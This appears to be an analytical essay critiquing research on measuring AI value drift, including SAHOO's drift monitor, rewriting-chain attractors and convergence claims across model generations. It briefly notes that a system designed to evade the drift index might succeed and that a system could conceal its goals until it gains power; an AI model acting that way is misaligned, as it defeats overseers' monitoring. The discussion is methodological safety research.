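Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a way to monitor a model that repeatedly criticises and revises its own work. They tested it with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 189 tasks split equally among programming, school mathematics, and questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. Each task ran for up to 20 cycles. In each cycle the model gave an answer, the framework scored it, and a new prompt used the scores to ask for a better one. Sahoo and colleagues call the result of each prompt an "improved model",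 but they describe no retraining, so the same weights seem to have produced every answer.

Their *Goal Drift Index* (GDI) compares the model's current answers with its first ones:

GDI = 0.38 · semantic + 0.29 · distributional + 0.21 · structural + 0.12 · lexical.

The semantic term compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from texts. Similar texts usually get similar lists. The distributional term is a Wasserstein distance between collections of embeddings. The structural term compares features such as length, number of lines and use of code blocks. The lexical term compares how often each word occurs. An index above 0.44 counts as too much drift and stops the process.

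The weights and the threshold come from a calibration in which people judged whether answers showed substantial drift. The calibration used 18 tasks with three cycles each, or 54 observations, although another passage gives the number of tasks as six. On the 189 test tasks, the mean index was 0.320 for programming, 0.330 for mathematics and 0.354 for the misconception questions. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that a system can improve itself while staying aligned if it has safeguards like theirs.

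That conclusion depends on the index measuring alignment, but the index measures text. Suppose a model's advice changes from "Never delete the backups without asking" to "Always delete the backups without asking". Five of the six words are the same, so the lexical term is 1/6 and adds 0.02 to the index. The structure hardly changes. Embeddings of sentences that share nearly all their words are often close, so the index would probably stay low. By contrast, an answer that keeps its meaning but doubles every structural feature, including length and number of lines, gets 0.21 from structure alone, nearly half the threshold.

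The index isn't a metric either. For each structural feature, the score is the size of the change divided by the starting value, capped at 1. Growing from 100 to 200 words scores 1, but shrinking back to 100 scores 0.5. Splitting a change into steps can also lower the total, since growing from 100 to 150 words and then to 200 scores 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83. The asymmetry alone means the contraction theorem doesn't apply to the index.

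The framework also counts violations of explicit rules, such as a ban on making things up, and these counts are a much more direct measure of harm. The model broke no rules in programming or mathematics, but it broke them 170 times on the misconception questions, including 91 fabrications. Yet the mean index for those questions was only about 0.03 higher than for the other tasks, and well below the threshold.

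A contraction argument would also require some drift, because a system whose values start slightly wrong has to move away from its starting point to correct them. The index counts this movement as drift, just as it counts corruption. If the starting error were large enough, the monitor would stop the correction partway. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that with a misaligned baseline, the index measures drift from misalignment. The framework is meant to preserve a model that is already good, and comparing each answer with the first one instead of the previous one helps catch slow changes that add up.

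They also acknowledge that new kinds of task need a new calibration, that many ethical rules are hard to write down, and that a system designed to evade the index might succeed. For very capable or deceptive systems, human oversight might stop working altogether.

### A constant below 1

Sahoo and colleagues define a "contractive regime", in which a constant r is below 1 and the average drift D follows the rule

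D(next cycle) = r · D(this cycle) + r · μ.

Here μ is the average gain in answer quality per cycle. Under this rule, drift settles at rμ/(1 − r).

The paper never estimates r, but its published averages allow two rough estimates, which disagree. Quality rises by an average of 0.088 over about 8.8 cycles, so μ is about 0.01. For drift to settle at its mean of 0.335, r must then be about 0.97. That is below 1, but drift would reach only about 0.05 after five cycles. In the experiments, drift levelled off at roughly 0.35 to 0.40 within three to five cycles, which implies a much smaller r.

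Elsewhere, the paper assumes that drift changes in each cycle by at most r times the change in quality. If quality rises steadily, a total gain of 0.088 can accompany a drift of 0.335 only if r is at least 3.8, which is far outside the contractive regime. If quality fluctuated a lot, r could be smaller. This version of r also depends on the units. If quality were scored out of 100 instead of out of 1, 3.8 would become 0.038, and the same system would count as contractive. A true contraction factor doesn't depend on the units, because they cancel.

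The experiments involved only one model, so even a sound estimate of r would describe only how far that model's answers move from its first answers. It would not show whether two systems with different values produce successors that are closer together than the original two.

The paper's convergence figures also conflict. It states that 27.5% of tasks converged, "173 of 189", but 173 of 189 is 91.5%. A table gives the rate as 91.0%, and a figure caption states that 72.5% of tasks did not converge. Whichever figure is right, "converged" means that answer quality changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row. A model's answers can stop improving while its values are still changing, or for reasons unrelated to its values.

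### Drift in one property at a time

Other researchers report several quantities separately instead of combining them into one index. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite a text 50 times, with each copy of a model receiving only the previous copy's version. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions (rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it), and ran each combination five times. No model was retrained, so only text passed from one step to the next.

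For each property of the text, they fitted a straight line that predicts its final value from its initial value:

final = I + s · initial.

The slope s is the share of an initial difference that survives 50 rewrites, so it acts as a contraction factor for one property. The strength of attraction is defined as 1 − s, and the line predicts that texts will converge to I/(1 − s). Toxicity had a stronger attractor than positivity, difficulty or length, and within a few steps nearly all texts had a toxicity close to zero. Attraction was also stronger when the instructions left more freedom. A single chain of rewrites therefore has several contraction factors, and how quickly the starting text's influence fades depends on which property you measure.

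The method found an attractor in all 72 combinations of model, instruction and property, but it can also find one when the texts never settle down. If a model ignored the text it received and wrote something with random positivity, the slope would be about 0 and the attraction would have the maximum strength of 1.

A straight line also has at most one attractor, but in two Llama models the distribution of the texts' positivity ended up with two peaks. Suppose that texts start evenly spread between −1 and 1, and that every text that starts below 0 ends at −0.5 and every text that starts above 0 ends at 0.5. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.75, so the method reports an attractor at 0 with a strength of 0.25. But no text ends at 0, and texts that start on opposite sides of 0 end up far apart.

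Measuring a single step can be misleading too. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one rewrite but much more toxic after nine.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how training changed the positions that Llama and Qwen models took on 550 questions in 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. The study measured how much the probability of each stance changed during a stage of training and, separately, how early in the stage the change happened.

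The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability that a small Llama model took a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the probability of neutrality by only 0.01 and of support by 0.15. Neither dataset's makers set out to teach views on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides.

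In the next stage, preference optimisation, a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues report that this caused "minimal to no" drift on standard datasets, because the better and worse answers usually expressed similar values. That description seems too strong, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. On a dataset designed to favour support for immigration, training on the same answers moved support by 0.00, 0.15 or 0.53, depending on the method. A transmission map therefore depends on the training method as well as on the data and the previous model. But these are stages in training one model, not successive generations, so the results don't show whether errors shrink over a lineage.

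*Value Dynamics* comes closer to a lineage. The project first trained small Qwen and OLMo models to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code, and it measured the tendency to write insecure code by asking the models about their coding habits. Then, in each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge chose two, and the model trained on those. The next measured value was close to the average of the chosen answers, with a mean error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1.

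The project predicts how far the average of the kept answers will differ from the average of all six by multiplying the spread of the six answers by the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. If the answers average 0.5 with a spread of 0.3, and the correlation is 0.6, the kept answers should average about 0.68. Predictions of where runs would end, made with this rule using only first-round measurements, had a mean error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for predictions that assumed no change.

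The rule also gives two reasons to doubt that such a process corrects errors by itself. If all six answers express the same value, the spread is zero and the value does not change, even if it is wrong. And if the judge prefers the wrong value, the model moves towards it. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the value rose in some and fell in others, because training changed the answers, which changed how the judge's preferences lined up with the value. Under contraction, the initial differences between these runs would have shrunk, but they grew. The project covers only two small model families, two values and short runs, but it did retrain a model repeatedly on its own output.

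### Three generations of released models

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, using three versions of the prompt. From one generation to the next, a model's score on a benchmark changed by an average of 8.00 percentage points, while chance alone would account for about 2.22. The score fell in 47.5% of cases.

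These changes didn't get smaller. According to the published scores, the average change was 7.5 points from the first generation to the second and 8.6 from the second to the third. Gemma's score on a social bias benchmark barely changed at first, going from 31.7 to 30.3, but then rose to 65.0.

We can use the same scores to check whether the four families are becoming more alike. The table gives the average gap between two families, in percentage points.

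| Benchmark | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 4.9 | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 9.0 | 17.4 | 11.4 |
| ToxiGen (toxic statements) | 12.9 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 3.7 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| XSTest (which requests to refuse) | 12.9 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Average of all five | 8.7 | 9.2 | 8.4 |

The gap fell by about two thirds on ToxiGen, much as it would under a contraction, but more than tripled on TruthfulQA. Averaging all five benchmarks hides both trends. Someone could argue that AI values are converging or diverging by choosing a benchmark that supports the claim.

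The results don't test a single transmission map, because different companies built the four model families and changed their methods between generations. They also don't show what would happen if each model designed the next, because people directed the development. Four of the five benchmarks were adapted versions, and a gap of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance. Fan and colleagues also warn against treating the amount of drift as a measure of trustworthiness. A score may double because the model became much better, and a model that was always bad may show no drift.

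### Three sources of false precision

False precision means stating a result more exactly than the concepts or measurements behind it allow. Sometimes this just means giving too many digits. Bhatia and colleagues set their model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to 0.7. Sahoo and colleagues set theirs to √2/2, or about 0.707, on the grounds that this maximises entropy. But entropy has no maximum there, because a higher temperature always makes the choice of words more random.

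The problem is more serious when the quantity is undefined. Saying that an AI is "0.1 away from human values" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies a distance and says whose values count. One test is whether two people who knew everything about a system could still get different numbers without either making a mistake. They could for SAHOO's constant r, by scoring quality on different scales. More data doesn't help, because no fact about the system determines the answer.

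A quantity can also be well defined but a poor proxy for the one that matters. Sahoo and colleagues give the drift index a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.042. This covers the randomness in the sampled text, but not the difference between a change in text and a change in values. A hundred times as many samples would make the interval much narrower without accounting for that difference. To find out how good the proxy is, researchers have to compare it with something closer to harm, such as the count of fabrications.

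Finally, a model can have the wrong form. A straight line fitted to a process with two end states gives a single attractor, and with enough data it gives that attractor's position to several decimal places. The statistical uncertainty shrinks with each new observation, but only because it is calculated on the assumption that the line is the right shape. Comparing the model with new cases can reveal the mistake. Here, it would be enough to look at where the texts end up.

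*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) describes how easily people confuse a model with the world. In "model-land", every quantity is well defined, the theorems hold, and researchers test simulations against other simulations. The confusion starts when a variable in the model has the same name as something real. Many central banks, for example, used models of the economy without a financial sector. A banking collapse like that of 2007–8 may not have been possible in those models, so they could not be used to predict one. Similarly, a model of an AI lineage that describes each system only by its distance from the right values cannot represent a system that conceals its goals until it has more power.

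Climate scientists have quantified this kind of uncertainty. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013 assessment, climate models produced a 90% range for the average global temperature in 2100, but experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within it. Their judgment raised the probability of a result outside the range from 10% to about 33%, which matters far more for planning than another decimal place in the range.

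Thompson and Smith suggest two ways out of model-land. For tasks like weather forecasting, they recommend comparing the model's many predictions with what happened. *Value Dynamics* did this on a small scale when it checked its forecasts against completed runs. Its 80% bands contained 89% of the final values, so they were if anything slightly too wide. For tasks like forecasting the climate in 2100, the outcome comes too late to test the model, so experts have to judge how far to trust it and say openly what it leaves out. Claims about AI systems far more powerful than today's are mostly of this second kind, even if a model gives good forecasts for a few rounds of training on a 4-billion-parameter system.

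### When a model is slightly wrong

*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that even the slightest error in the form of a nonlinear model undermines predictions that people could use for decisions. Thompson and Smith call this the "hawkmoth effect". It comes from slightly wrong equations and can occur even when the starting conditions are exactly right, whereas in the better-known butterfly effect, a small error in the starting conditions grows until it ruins a forecast.

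The argument relies on *structural stability*. A process is structurally stable if every sufficiently similar process behaves in the same way, apart from a continuous relabelling of its states. Many nonlinear processes lack this property, so a tiny change in their equations can produce a different kind of behaviour.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg and co-authors have disputed the argument. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) accepts that model error sometimes destroys a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but questions how common this is. One objection is that calling a model "slightly wrong" has no meaning until someone specifies which models are close to one another. This requires at least a topology on the set of models, and there is often no natural choice of distance. Another objection is that losing structural stability doesn't imply large errors.

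An example supports that second objection. The rule x → x leaves every set of values unchanged, while x → 0.999999x eventually brings every set close to 0. No relabelling can turn one rule into the other, since the first has infinitely many fixed points and the second has one. Yet if both start at 1, they differ by only 0.0001 after 100 generations. After ten million generations they differ by almost 1, so whether the error matters depends on how far ahead you need to predict.

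Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail, and restate their claim as one about models whose dynamics are structurally unstable. *Climate modelling and structural stability* notes that people sometimes use the term "hawkmoth effect" loosely, which has probably added to the confusion. The critics seem right that instability alone doesn't imply large errors. But that doesn't make any particular model trustworthy, and we still have to check how wrong it is and how fast its errors grow.

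Contraction models do unusually well on this score. Suppose that a model T shrinks every distance by a factor of k, and that the real transmission map S never differs from it by more than ε, so that d(Ty, Sy) ≤ ε for every y. If the model predicts x and the real system is at y, then after one more generation

d(Tx, Sy) ≤ d(Tx, Ty) + d(Ty, Sy) ≤ k · d(x, y) + ε.

If the model and the real lineage start at the same point, the gap between them therefore stays within ε/(1 − k) however many generations pass. This bound is 5ε when k = 0.8 but 100ε when k = 0.99. So a slightly wrong contraction model makes only slightly wrong predictions, provided that k isn't too close to 1 and every generation stays in the region where the assumptions hold.

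But ε is a distance between values, so answering the critics' question about what "slightly wrong" means still requires choosing which distance to use. Because ε must also cover the worst case in the region, a model that is right on average but badly wrong about one kind of successor has a large ε.

Formal models are still useful, and Thompson and Smith want people to use them more carefully, not abandon them. Sahoo and colleagues' rule for drift was precise enough to compare with their data, unlike a general claim that values stay stable as systems improve. Models can also support conclusions that don't depend on exact numbers. The formula in *Value Dynamics* implies that a judge can't change a value on which all the candidate answers agree, whatever the judge prefers. This suggested adding answers from the original model to a run that had become stuck, and in a single experiment, the value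 began to move again.

### Reporting a convergence claim

Someone who claims that a lineage's values are converging should choose the distance before seeing the results. Otherwise they can pick ToxiGen from the five benchmarks above and ignore TruthfulQA. Fan and colleagues designated one main measure and labelled everything else exploratory. They also repeated the main analysis leaving out each benchmark and each model family in turn, and the average change stayed between 6.36 and 9.43 points. Their paper lists which claims the data support, which the data only suggest, and which the data can't address, such as claims about larger models.

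The report should also explain why a small distance would mean little harm. If regret has a proven bound, the report should give the constant and the assumptions behind it. If the only evidence is a correlation with harm on past tasks, the report should state that, along with whether later systems will face similar tasks. A modest summary of SAHOO would be that over as many as 20 rounds of revision, one small model's answers stayed fairly similar to its first answers, but the model broke explicit rules 170 times in one of three subjects. This summary is useful and makes no claim that values contract.

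A report should include results under rival distances, especially when they disagree. If behaviour converges on ordinary requests but not in long tasks, readers need both results. It also helps to say whether the disagreement comes from a temporary rise under one distance or from a lineage that never converges, because a temporary rise is much less worrying.

Estimates of k need particularly wide error margins, because dividing one small distance by another magnifies their errors. Suppose two systems are 0.10 apart and their successors are 0.08 apart, which suggests k is 0.8. If each measurement could be off by 0.042, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 2.1, so the successors might be much closer together than their predecessors or twice as far apart. Starting with systems that are further apart reduces this problem, but a contraction argument about near misses also needs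 evidence about systems that are close together.

The report should give the largest ratio the researchers found, not just the average, and describe how hard they looked for a larger one. They could repeat runs with different random seeds, include systems that differ in their willingness to accept correction, and search for situations where the successors move apart. Suppose they test 100 randomly chosen pairs of systems and find no ratio above 0.8. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 3% of all pairs could still exceed 0.8, and even that limit doesn't apply to kinds of pairs they never sampled.
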